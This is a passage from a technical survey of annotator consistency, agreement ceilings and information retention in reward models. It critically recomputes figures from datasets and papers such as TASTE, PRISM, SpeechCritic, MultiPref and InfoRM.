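This ratio measures how widely an annotator's ratings spread across different prompts, not whether the annotator would repeat them. Suppose five privacy prompts range from innocent to dangerous. An annotator who scores them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 has a large spread, while one who scores them all between 90 and 100 has a small one. The first annotator may well be more discerning, but each might repeat their own scores exactly a week later.

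Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm rating, and concluded that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. The measure could also produce this pattern, because strict annotators who rate everything in a theme close to 100 have little room for variation and so appear consistent.

The two headline figures also need qualifying. The 13.2 points are the difference between the two groups' averages. If the groups contributed equal numbers of ratings, removing the more variable one would move the overall average by half that, or 6.6 points. For the flipped verdicts, the appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the low-ratio group, and on 11 when all five came from the high-ratio group. *PluriHarms* has 150 prompts,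 so 17 would be about 11%. The reported 18.6% is close to the combined total of 28 out of 150, which would count changes caused by removing either group.

Using only a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, but the paper doesn't report that baseline. The experiment shows that harm labels from small panels depend on who is on them, but not that the removed annotators had less stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

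Filtering annotators can also remove the tastes that a retest is meant to find. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators by a weighted combination of their agreement with themselves and with others. If two annotators are equally consistent, the one with the more unusual taste gets a lower score unless all the weight is on self-agreement. This is reasonable when a task has right answers, but filtering preference data by this score would raise the measured agreement partly by excluding a minority.

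### Designing a retest

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, preferably in a different session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. For foundational datasets that many people will use, or for research on annotation methods, they recommend repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks.

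The example has 10,000 items and 10,000 original ratings, so each item has only one annotator. Having those annotators rate their items again would show how much of the variance is stable, but not how much of the stable part is shared between people and how much is individual taste. Separating the two requires several annotators to rate some of the items, and some of those annotators to rate them again.

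Ghafouri and colleagues also say that 15–20 repeats are enough to estimate one annotator's consistency. That is optimistic if consistency means a correlation. With 20 repeats and an observed correlation of 0.60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. Twenty repeats can be enough to detect someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. Pooling the 500 repeats from all five people in the example would narrow the interval to between 0.54 and 0.65 if the repeats were independent. A population-wide personal ceiling is therefore much easier to estimate than any one person's.

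Annotators may also remember their first answer and repeat it. If they do so for a quarter of the items in the running example, the correlation between rounds rises from 0.60 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70. The estimated share of taste then rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the personal ceiling from 0.77 to 0.84. A perfect annotator-aware model would wrongly appear to have room for improvement. A longer interval between rounds makes annotators less likely to remember their answers.

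Reversing the order of the responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* did, guards against another false kind of consistency. An annotator who always picks the response on the left looks perfectly consistent unless the order is reversed, which makes them contradict themselves every time. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants preferred the rightmost conversation 28.6% of the time instead of the expected 25%, so such habits can exist but were weak there.

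Other problems make consistency look too low. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) repeats methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retests can encourage carelessness and lower standards as people tire. People also learn from the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares labels that the same people gave to the same texts before and after a period of annotation. Those labels could differ because of better understanding as well as noise, so a retest after practice may describe the annotators better than their first attempt.

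### Changing tastes and stable misreadings

A longer interval reduces the effect of memory but gives tastes more time to change. If an annotator's tastes in the two sessions correlate at 0.80, the correlation between rounds in the running example falls from 0.60 to 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.54. The change in taste counts as occasion noise and lowers the personal ceiling to 0.73. This lower ceiling is right for a model that has to predict people's choices after the same delay. An interval of a few days is better for measuring how much of the original judgements a model has retained.

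The PRISM participants provide some evidence about longer periods. When they saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 46.8% chose to edit it. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. This result can't replace a second round of judgements, because people may agree with their own words out of politeness or a wish to seem consistent, and may interpret a general principle differently when they judge an actual response.

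Stable misreadings, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative", are harder to detect because the annotator repeats them at every retest, so they are counted as taste. Suppose they account for half of the annotator-specific variance in the running example, or 0.15. A model that perfectly predicted each annotator's opinion of helpfulness, in the sense the developers meant, would then correlate with single judgements at √0.45 = 0.67. A model that also learned who misread the instructions could reach 0.77 and would appear better.

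Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, and testing whether some items work differently for different groups. Developers could also clarify the instructions and repeat the whole crossed design with new annotators. If the annotator-specific share fell, some of what looked like taste was probably a difference in interpretation.

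## Ceilings computed from existing preference datasets

Almost no preference dataset includes repeated judgements of the same item by the same person. But some keep several annotators' votes on each item, which researchers can use to estimate the ceiling for a reward model given only the text. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of votes per item and on which agreement figures the developers publish.

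### Reported agreement rates

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, cite older agreement rates for text. Two raters agreed on 73–77% of comparisons between summaries, and on 63% of comparisons between responses judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Broukhim and colleagues object that such percentages are hard to compare across studies and don't show how reliability grows with the size of the panel. The table adds more recent datasets and uses the formulas from earlier sections to convert each figure into a ceiling for predicting one annotator's judgement.

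| Text judged | Annotators | Year | Reported agreement | Ceiling for one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Two at a time | 2020 (historical) | 73–77% | Accuracy of 73–87% |
| Helpful and harmless responses | Two at a time | 2022 (historical) | 63% | Accuracy of 63–75% |
| MultiPref | 4 per pair | 2024 (historical) | Weighted kappa of 0.27 | Correlation of 0.52 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 per pair | 2024 (historical) | Weighted kappa of 0.39 | Correlation of 0.62 |
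| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 kept out of 3–5 | 2025 | Weighted kappa of 0.89 | None, because of the filter |
| PRISM responses, rated by new people | About 9 per response | 2026 | Intraclass correlation of 0.24 | Correlation of 0.49 |

The conversion from kappa works because this version of kappa nearly equals the correlation between two annotators' ratings when those ratings have similar averages and spreads. The historical figures come from comparisons of older language models' responses, so they may not apply to the pairs developers collect now.

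A reward model that predicts 75% of individual judgements could be close to the ceiling on the 2022 comparisons but up to 12 points below it on the summaries. Some low agreement figures also have technical causes. Broukhim and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.03 for their participants' raw choices between A, B and a tie in the text condition, but the order of the responses varied between participants, so two people who preferred the same response could give it different letters.

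### Ten sources of disagreement

To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). In MultiPref, annotators chose a response and marked it as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, they scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

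They called a pair *diverging* if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences or saw a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. These shares depend on panel size as well as on people's preferences. If each annotator had a 10% chance of picking the less popular response, 27% of three-person panels and 41% of five-person panels would be split.

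Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten sources of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled the sources in 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
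| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
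| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several sources. In one underspecified task, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed the server's command prompt. Annotators could reasonably prefer either.

The low shares for errors fit Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that style, underspecified prompts and similar factors influence more than 75% of the disagreements. These errors are mistakes in the responses, and annotators may have disagreed because some missed them or considered them unimportant.

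This is good evidence that the contested responses often differ in ways people could reasonably care about, but weaker evidence that those differences caused the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts, and their labels cover only diverging pairs. Many pairs on which annotators agree probably also differ in length or format, and we would need to know how many before attributing 38% of the splits to verbosity. The samples are also small, so with 50 to 100 pairs, a share of 20% has a margin of error of 8 to 11 points.

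The taxonomy is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for setting a ceiling. Developers could resolve some underspecified tasks by rewriting the prompt or asking the user to clarify. Disagreements about verbosity might persist, and a model that is told who the annotator is could predict them if each person's preference is stable.

### Five designers per pair

*TASTE* reports its votes in enough detail to examine a ceiling much more closely. It has two groups of five professional designers. For each prompt, a designer compared all six pairs of images from four image generators. The dataset covers nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography, with 80 prompts for each, for a total of 4,320 pairs. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of the pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%.

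*TASTE* offers two ceilings for a model that predicts the panel's majority. The *single-rater ceiling* of 0.741 is the average share of votes that the winning image received:

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741.

This formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority. Strict leave-one-out removes that vote, which lowers the accuracy on 3–2 pairs from 0.6 to 0.3 (with ties counted as half right) and leaves the other pairs unchanged:

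0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.60.

The other ceiling in *TASTE*, 0.767, is the score a model would get if it were always right on the unanimous and 4–1 pairs and guessed on the 3–2 pairs.

None of these figures is an upper bound for a model that predicts the panel's majority. The leave-one-out figure describes a single designer, whose vote contains personal taste and occasion noise. A perfect model can do better because it has neither. The 0.741 and 0.767 can be too high or too low as ceilings. Designers who flipped coins would score 0.69 on both, but no model could predict their majority with accuracy above 0.50. *TASTE* reports a random baseline of 0.625 for its average vote share, but 0.625 is the probability of a 3–2 split. The correct baseline is 0.69, which puts the designers' 0.741 about 5 points above chance instead of the 12 implied by the reported baseline.

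The 0.767 can also be too low because a perfect model would not have to guess on 3–2 pairs. If 69% of all designers prefer one image, a random panel of five will sometimes split 3–2, and that image will have the three votes in 69% of those cases. A perfect model would always pick that image, so it would match the panel's majority more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

### A better range for *TASTE*

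Five votes per pair contain enough information to narrow down the real ceiling. Let d again be the lead of the more popular image in the population, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. If five designers vote independently, the probabilities are

unanimous = (1 + 10d² + 5d⁴)/16

3–2 split = 5(1 − d²)²/8.

Setting the averages of these expressions equal to the observed shares gives an average d² of 0.152 and an average d⁴ of 0.050. The average d² corresponds to an inter-annotator agreement of 57.6%. *TASTE* separately reports the average correlation between two designers' rankings, which implies the same figure.

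Many mixtures of easy and contested pairs have these two averages. At one extreme, 47% of pairs split the population 79 to 21 and the rest split it evenly. At the other, 3.5% of pairs are unanimous and the rest split the population 67 to 33. Between these extremes, a perfect model would predict a new designer's vote 63–69% of the time and the majority of a random panel of five 70–81% of the time. These ranges are new calculations from the published shares, and the table compares them with the figures in *TASTE*.

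| Votes | Share of pairs | Single-rater ceiling | Strict leave-one-out | Ceiling with guesses on 3–2 | Ceiling for a random panel | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.653 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.76–0.90 | 0.600 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.602 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.60 | 0.767 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.611 |

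The range does not include sampling error, and it depends on treating the designers as a random panel. Each group's five designers judged all of that group's prompts, so one could instead treat them as a fixed panel, and the ceiling could then be as high as 100%.

The trained model, which reached 0.611, was the best of several versions. It processed both images together, so it could use comparisons that no difference between two separate scores can express. Most of the other versions scored each image separately and subtracted the scores, as an ordinary reward model does, and the best of those reached 0.583.

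*TASTE* observes that the trained model is as accurate as a random annotator on 3–2 pairs, where both score 60%. But the annotator's score is 60% by definition, because three of the five people in any 3–2 split are in the majority. It is more informative to compare the model with the new range. The model may be close to the ceiling on 3–2 pairs, but it scores 65% on unanimous pairs, where at least 90% should be possible. Most of the avoidable errors are therefore on pairs where the designers largely agree.

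The nine existing models that *TASTE* tested without further training agreed with the designers' majority between 50% and 54% of the time. Since the ceiling is at least about 70%, disagreement among the designers can't explain such low scores.

### Whether the designers form camps

A split vote could also mean that the panel contains groups with different tastes. *TASTE* tries to rule this out by counting majority cycles, in which the panel prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A. If designers ranked the images at random, 21% of prompts would have a cycle. The observed rates for the nine criteria range from 6% to 15%. *TASTE* argues that groups with different tastes would have raised the rate above 21%, so the designers must share one weak order of preference, with individual noise.

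But a panel of five split into two camps can't produce a cycle if the members of each camp rank the images identically. One camp has at least three members, so the majority always follows its ranking. Cycles require at least three different rankings or some noise. The low rates are therefore compatible with two camps, even if the camps have opposite preferences.

Because the same designers judged many prompts, the data show some lasting differences between them. In the group that judged aesthetics, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer for each of the five criteria. In the other group, this was true of one designer for three of the four criteria. Such a designer might have unusual taste or be less consistent than the others, and either would lower their agreement with everyone else.

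### Spoken and written responses

Broukhim and colleagues show how an unreliable panel can make a real change in preferences hard to measure. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and recruited people in the United States to rate the responses from 1 to 100. One group read the responses and another heard a computer voice read them aloud. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each response had about nine ratings from each group. For each prompt, the response with the higher average rating counted as the group's winner.

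Readers and listeners chose the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that preferences collected for text may not be suitable for speech. But interpreting the 53% requires knowing how often each group would agree with itself. The researchers tested this on sets of 30 prompts by repeatedly splitting each group at random and comparing the winners in the two halves. The halves agreed 54% of the time for text and 56% for speech, with 95% intervals from 43% to about 70%.

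Each half has only four or five raters per response, so two full panels should agree a little more often than the halves do. If ratings are normally distributed and the medium makes no difference, these figures imply that readers and listeners would choose the same winner about 59% of the time. With 100 prompts, a result of 53% is within sampling error of 59%.

Other evidence from the same experiment does support an effect of the medium. A statistical model of the individual ratings fitted significantly better when the effect of speech could differ between prompts. For example, when a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred a response with three facts, by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred one with a single fact, by 91 to 58. This was the largest reversal among the 100 prompts, so chance probably exaggerated it, but participants' comments suggest a reason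 for it. Readers appreciated the additional facts, and a listener complained that the longer response "went off course". A ceiling estimated from readers may therefore not apply to a reward model for a voice assistant.

The low agreement between halves seems inconsistent with the reliability of 0.74 that Broukhim and colleagues report for the text group's average ratings. This is probably partly because the 0.74 includes differences between prompts. If people like both responses to an easy question and dislike both responses to a hard one, their ratings will look reliable, but that reliability doesn't help decide which response to the same question is better. Reliability was also lower on the sets of 30 prompts than on all 100. Developers who train on comparisons should therefore estimate reliability from the differences between paired responses.

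Under the same normality assumption, a perfect model would predict the full panel's winner about 66% of the time for text and 70% for speech. The intervals range from 50% to over 80%, so 30 prompts are far too few to estimate a useful ceiling.

Some of the disagreement comes from pairs that people consider equally good. Participants could declare a tie, and readers and listeners in the follow-up sets did so in about a third of comparisons. Ratings by AI models helped identify the contested pairs. When GPT-4o gave the two responses very different scores, a single person's rating matched the full panel's winner on 76–78% of prompts. The match rate fell to 49–52% when GPT-4o's scores were closest. These percentages are slightly too high because the panel includes the person's own rating, but the contrast could help developers decide which pairs need more votes.

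### Why SpeechCritic reports a reference

For SpeechCritic, Huo and colleagues use the same formula as *TASTE* does for its single-rater ceiling, which gives 85.8% for Japanese. They call the result a human agreement *reference* rather than a ceiling because including the listener's own vote makes it mildly optimistic. They add that it is not a justification for a model's errors or evidence that the disagreement is irreducible.

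Huo and colleagues decided against leave-one-out because it is severely biased downwards with three listeners. Removing someone from the winning side of a 2–1 vote leaves a tie. On the test set, where 160 comparisons were unanimous and 116 split 2–1, leave-one-out would give 72% if ties count as half right. The reference for the 2–1 comparisons is always 66.7%, because two of the three listeners are in the majority. All 20 listeners judged a separate set of 30 comparisons, which would allow a less biased estimate, but Huo and colleagues consider that set too small to represent the whole test.

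Their caution matters when it comes to judging a trained model. The best version of SpeechCritic matched the majority on 73.9% of comparisons, which looks 12 points worse than a human. It scored 85.9% on unanimous comparisons and 56.9% on the others. Two invented populations would both produce the observed mix of unanimous and split votes, but they give very different ceilings:

| Population | Ceiling on unanimous votes | Ceiling on 2–1 votes |
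|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 44% of comparisons, evenly split on the rest | 88% | 50% |
| Split 83 to 17 on every comparison | 99% | 83% |
| *SpeechCritic's score* | 85.9% | 56.9% |

SpeechCritic would have almost nothing left to learn in the first population, but in the second it would have lost a great deal of information, mostly on the comparisons that divide listeners. Three votes per comparison are too few to tell these cases apart.

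Agreement also varies with the material. Huo and colleagues repeated the procedure with Spanish speech, where 136 test comparisons were unanimous and 156 were split. Two listeners therefore agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 72% for Japanese. A model with the same accuracy in both languages would be closer to the ceiling in Spanish if the two datasets had a similar mix of easy and contested comparisons.

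### Splits without a known cause

More votes per item would narrow these ranges but would not show why judges split. An even split between two responses could mean that some judges consistently prefer each one, or that no judge has a preference and all of them pick at random.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, raise the further possibility that both responses are acceptable. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three responses to each prompt, with three people per prompt, and let them accept any number of the responses. For instance, a question about the year of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers, 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia in its wider form was established. An annotator who had to choose between them might pick either one without thinking the other was wrong.

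On 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers with real support. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each person had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The count therefore provides no evidence that people agreed on which responses were acceptable, although many of the responses may well have been acceptable.

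Letting annotators declare a tie or accept both responses would at least separate indifference from a stated preference. *TASTE* offered designers no such option, and SpeechCritic offered it only for individual qualities such as emotion and timing, not for the overall choice. Some split votes in both datasets may therefore come from annotators who heard or saw no important difference.

A stated preference may still change. In a 3–2 vote from *TASTE*, three designers may have a lasting preference for one image and two for the other, so a second vote would produce the same result. If all five were indifferent, the same image would win 3–2 again only 31% of the time. Only a second round of votes could distinguish these cases.

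## Measurements on trained reward models: locating the lost information

The votes on a dataset give an estimate of how much information a perfect model could have about people's choices. Comparing a trained reward model with that estimate shows how much of this information the model has lost, and measurements inside the network can help show where.

### The retention ratio

The retention ratio is the information a reward model carries about the judgements, divided by the available information:

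retention ratio = (H(Y) − L) / (H(Y) − E[H(p)]).

L is the model's log loss in bits on held-out votes, after recalibration. With balanced labels, H(Y) is 1 bit. The ratio is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model whose scores are unrelated to the votes.

Recalibration is necessary because log loss penalises misplaced confidence as well as missing information. Suppose a reward model picks the more popular response on every pair in the uniform dataset, where annotators always split 75 to 25, but gives each choice a probability of 0.95. Its log loss is 1.14 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by assigning 0.5 to every response. Changing every 0.95 to 0.75 lowers the loss to 0.81 bits, the lowest possible, so the excess loss came entirely from overconfidence rather than missing information.

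Recalibration requires splitting the held-out pairs into two sets, one to fit a non-decreasing function that converts score differences into probabilities and the other to calculate L. Using the same votes for both steps would make L too low. The votes must also be individual votes, because majority labels have a different ceiling.

No study seems to have reported a retention ratio in bits for a reward model. *TripScore* (2025) reports a similar ratio based on agreement. It compares how a model and human annotators assess travel plans, with three possible outcomes for each assessment. Two annotators agreed 71.7% of the time. *TripScore* assumes that every item has one right answer, that each annotator gives it with the same probability r, and that errors fall evenly on the other two answers. Two annotators then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)²/2, so r is 0.839. The model agreed with annotators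 60.3% of the time, so under the same assumptions it gave the right answer 68.9% of the time. Dividing 0.689 by 0.839 gives the reported result, 82% of the "human reliability ceiling".

But 0.839 describes a typical annotator, and a perfect model would always give the right answer. Guessing would be right a third of the time, so the model is only 53% of the way from guessing to perfection. Assuming a single right answer also rules out differences in taste. *TripScore* checks its assumptions by predicting how often three annotators all agree, and the prediction fits the observed 59%. This is weak support, because a population whose answers were always divided between just two of the options would give 58%.

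### One log loss, two datasets

Suppose a reward model has a log loss of 0.88 bits on balanced labels, so it retains 0.12 bits. That is 63% of the 0.19 bits available in the uniform dataset, but only 24% of the 0.50 bits in the mixed dataset, where half the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split.

Accuracy would not show this difference. A model that predicts 70% of votes and is equally confident about every pair has a log loss of 0.88 bits on either dataset. In the mixed dataset, it picks the preferred response on 90% of the unanimous pairs but fails to distinguish these pairs from the contested ones. If it could distinguish them, it would retain 0.27 bits while making the same choices.

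Two votes per pair determine the available information only to within a range, so the ratio is also a range. It is 48% to 63% for the uniform dataset, where agreement is 0.625, and 24% to 30% for the mixed dataset, where agreement is 0.75.

If the ceiling is too high, a model appears to have lost information that never existed. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) compares automatic measures of speech quality with listeners' choices between two clips. Its ceiling is the share of listeners who agree with the majority on pairs with a clear majority, which is 0.764 for speech from four commercial systems. But when it randomly splits the fifteen listeners for each pair into halves, the two majorities agree only 53% of the time, so the listeners' preferences have very little in common. Keeping only pairs with a clear majority raises the ceiling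 because some of those majorities arose by chance. If "clear" meant at least 11 of 15 votes, listeners who flipped coins would produce a ceiling of 0.76.

### Probes and usable information

A probe is a small predictor trained on the internal activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. One can find out what a reward model's representation retains by training a probe to predict votes from the final hidden states of the two responses. The probe's held-out log loss converts to bits in the same way as the score's.

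The result depends on what the probe is able to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set of predictors, V:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that a predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is ordinary (Shannon) mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans for someone with unlimited computing power and almost none for anyone else. Decrypting the messages creates usable information but does not add Shannon information.

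Removing predictors from V cannot reduce the lowest possible loss. Even a very simple probe can give every vote the same probability, so H_V(Y) stays at H(Y) and the smaller set yields the same amount of usable information or less. A weak probe can therefore understate what a representation contains.

For example, suppose people prefer the longer response when the user asked for detail and the shorter one when the user asked for brevity. The hidden state might encode the request and the length separately. A linear probe on the difference between the two hidden states recovers only the length, because the request is the same for both responses and cancels out. If half the users want detail, length alone doesn't predict the votes, so the probe recovers 0 bits. A probe that can combine the two features could predict every vote. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable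 Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

A probe can also fall short of the best predictor in V because its training data is limited. Apart from sampling error, the bits it achieves on held-out votes are a lower bound on what that predictor would achieve. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from training data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the flexibility of V. For preference data, this guarantee is loose. With 10,000 pairs and probabilities kept between 5% and 95%, one of its two terms alone allows an error of 0.21 bits at 90% confidence, which is more than all the information in the uniform dataset. A test on 10,000 fresh pairs is far more precise, with a standard error of about 0.007 bits.

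An unlimited probe could also mislead, because the hidden state is a long list of numbers that might encode the entire text in scrambled form. The measured loss would then be zero, even if no practical readout could use the information. A single score could encode the text in its decimal places too, which is one reason to require a non-decreasing function when recalibrating. Reporting results for a linear probe and a small neural network is more useful, since developers could realistically use either as a readout.

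### Readout or earlier

A reward model turns text into a representation and the representation into a score. Processing can't add information about the votes, so

I(Y; score) ≤ I(Y; representation) ≤ I(Y; text).

The last quantity is the available information. If the score contains less information than the representation, the loss occurs at the readout, and if the representation contains less than the text, the loss occurs earlier in the network.

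This chain holds for Shannon information but can fail for usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a feature computed from a text can have more usable information than the text itself, because it makes existing information easier to use. Estimating I(Y; text) by training another model on the text would run into this problem. An estimate based on votes avoids it, because no predictor that receives only the text can do better than p. For the first inequality to hold for the measured values too, the set of probes has to include the reward model's own readout.

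Suppose that, of the 0.50 bits available on the mixed dataset, the score retains 0.12 and a probe recovers 0.40. A better probe could only raise the 0.40, so the readout has lost at least 0.28 bits and the rest of the network has lost at most 0.10.

The usual readout is a linear layer, so a linear probe on the difference between two hidden states has the same form as a Bradley-Terry readout. If the probe does much better than the original readout, the developers probably trained the original on different labels, such as majority votes, or trained it poorly. If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, the representation contains information that no linear readout can use. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) proposes using such information by adding the hidden states as features when training the language model. The paper criticizes most RLHF pipelines for compressing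 a rich hidden state into a single number.

Some information can't fit into any single score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers a common setup in which annotators have different utilities but developers fit one score to their pooled votes. In an invented example, three equally large groups rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score, so it retains none of the 0.08 bits of information available in each vote. Only a model that compares the responses directly could recover that information.

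### Results from probes

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of probe results. Its benchmark, MRMBench, trains linear probes on the final hidden states of reward models to predict human ratings of harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with ordinary language models as baselines. In the easier version, which has two labels per task, the probe for the small reward model RM-Gemma-2B predicted correctness ratings with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the baseline Gemma-2-2B. On harmlessness, its accuracy was 54.5%, below the baseline's 68.7%. Huo, Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models often struggle to capture several dimensions at once.

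Some of the low scores may come from undertrained probes, so they don't establish that preference training removed information about harm. A much larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, also scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, and five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Probes that always chose the more common label would produce such repeats. The probes also received only 80 to 115 updates (one pass through about 10,000 to 15,000 examples in batches of 128), with a learning rate of at most 0.00005. Training them for longer would test this explanation, and log loss would be more informative than accuracy. MRMBench's probes also predict ratings of individual qualities, not choices between responses, so the results don't convert into a retention ratio.

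*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) predicts human choices from the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model not trained as a reward model. A linear probe picks the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs, and a nonlinear probe does so in about 65%. With balanced labels, these accuracies imply at least 0.04 and 0.07 bits of information about the choice, so the nonlinear probe may recover almost twice as much as the linear one.

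The same work shows how easily probing goes wrong. Its first version reported that a probe scoring each reply on its own was right only 21.75% of the time, and concluded that the model represents preference only as a comparison. Accuracy that far below 50% is suspicious, because reversing the probe's choices would make it right about 78% of the time. The current version corrects the main figures and says that linear probes cannot settle the question.

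### Reward models that discard information on purpose

Some reward models limit what their representation contains. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, use an *information bottleneck*, which is meant to keep what predicts preferences and discard everything else. For each response, a language model produces the mean and spread of a list of numbers, 128 in the best-performing setup. The system draws random values from that distribution, and a small network turns them into a score. Training maximises

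I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y),

where S is the noisy representation, X the text and Y the preference. The first term is the information about preferences, and the second is whatever else S contains about the text. The weight β sets the price of that extra content.

Neither term can be calculated directly, so Miao and colleagues use bounds:

- For the first term, they use the model's log-likelihood, which is the negative of its log loss. Their formula omits H(Y), a constant that makes no difference to training. Adding it back gives I(S; Y) ≥ H(Y) − log loss. The validation loss of such a model therefore already gives a lower bound on the numerator of the retention ratio.
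- For the second term, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far each response's distribution is from a fixed standard one. This is an upper bound on everything S contains about the text, so it is also an upper bound on I(S; Y). But it is unlikely to be a useful one. Even a tenth of a bit for each of the 128 numbers adds up to 12.8 bits per response, and a vote contains at most 1.

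The bottleneck can also discard relevant information. The best value of β in their tests was 0.1. At that value, a feature that takes up 0.2 bits of the representation incurs a penalty of 0.02 bits, which outweighs a gain of 0.01 bits of information about the preference. The bottleneck may therefore remove weakly predictive features, perhaps including some that matter only to a few annotators, along with the irrelevant ones.

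Miao and colleagues give length as an example of information to discard. They accept that people like detail, but consider length by itself irrelevant. As evidence, they show that language models trained with InfoRM write shorter responses than those trained with a standard reward model. This evidence is indirect, because nothing in the objective marks length as something to discard. If annotators favour long responses, length predicts their votes and the first term rewards keeping it. Training a probe to predict length from the 128 numbers would be a more direct test.

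Discarding information seems to have done little harm to accuracy on familiar data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the successor to that paper, compares the two kinds of reward model using four different language models. On the two test sets that resemble the training data, accuracies were within half a point of each other in seven of eight comparisons, and InfoRM was 2.4 points better in the eighth. On RewardBench, which has different data, InfoRM was better by 1.2 to 3.8 points.

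These accuracies allow a rough calculation of the retention ratio. The standard reward models predicted about 74% of choices on the helpfulness test set, which implies that they retained at least 0.17 bits. Broukhim and colleagues cite a 63% rate of agreement between two annotators for such judgements. At that rate, at most 0.26 bits were available, so the models retained at least 65% of the available information. The main weakness of this calculation is that the agreement rate may come from different pairs and annotators than the test set.

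A simulation from the 2024 paper would allow a better test of whether an estimated retention ratio is accurate, although Miao and colleagues used it to study what happens when a language model exploits errors in its reward model. They used a large reward model instead of humans to label pairs of responses, then reversed 25% of the labels. If the reversals were random, the available information is exactly that of the uniform dataset, 0.19 bits.

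### Shared biases and missing context

If all annotators favour long responses, the ceiling counts that bias as signal. A reward model can then reach a high retention ratio by learning the bias, while one designed to ignore length gets a lower ratio. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* similarly cautions that its ceiling limits agreement with the people in the study, not with an ideal judge.

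To see how much of the ratio depends on length, one can measure how much information the score adds to length. Suppose that on the uniform dataset length alone provides 0.07 bits, and length and score together provide 0.13, so the score adds 0.06 bits. The text provides 0.19 − 0.07 = 0.12 bits beyond length, so the model has retained half of that information, compared with 63% overall.

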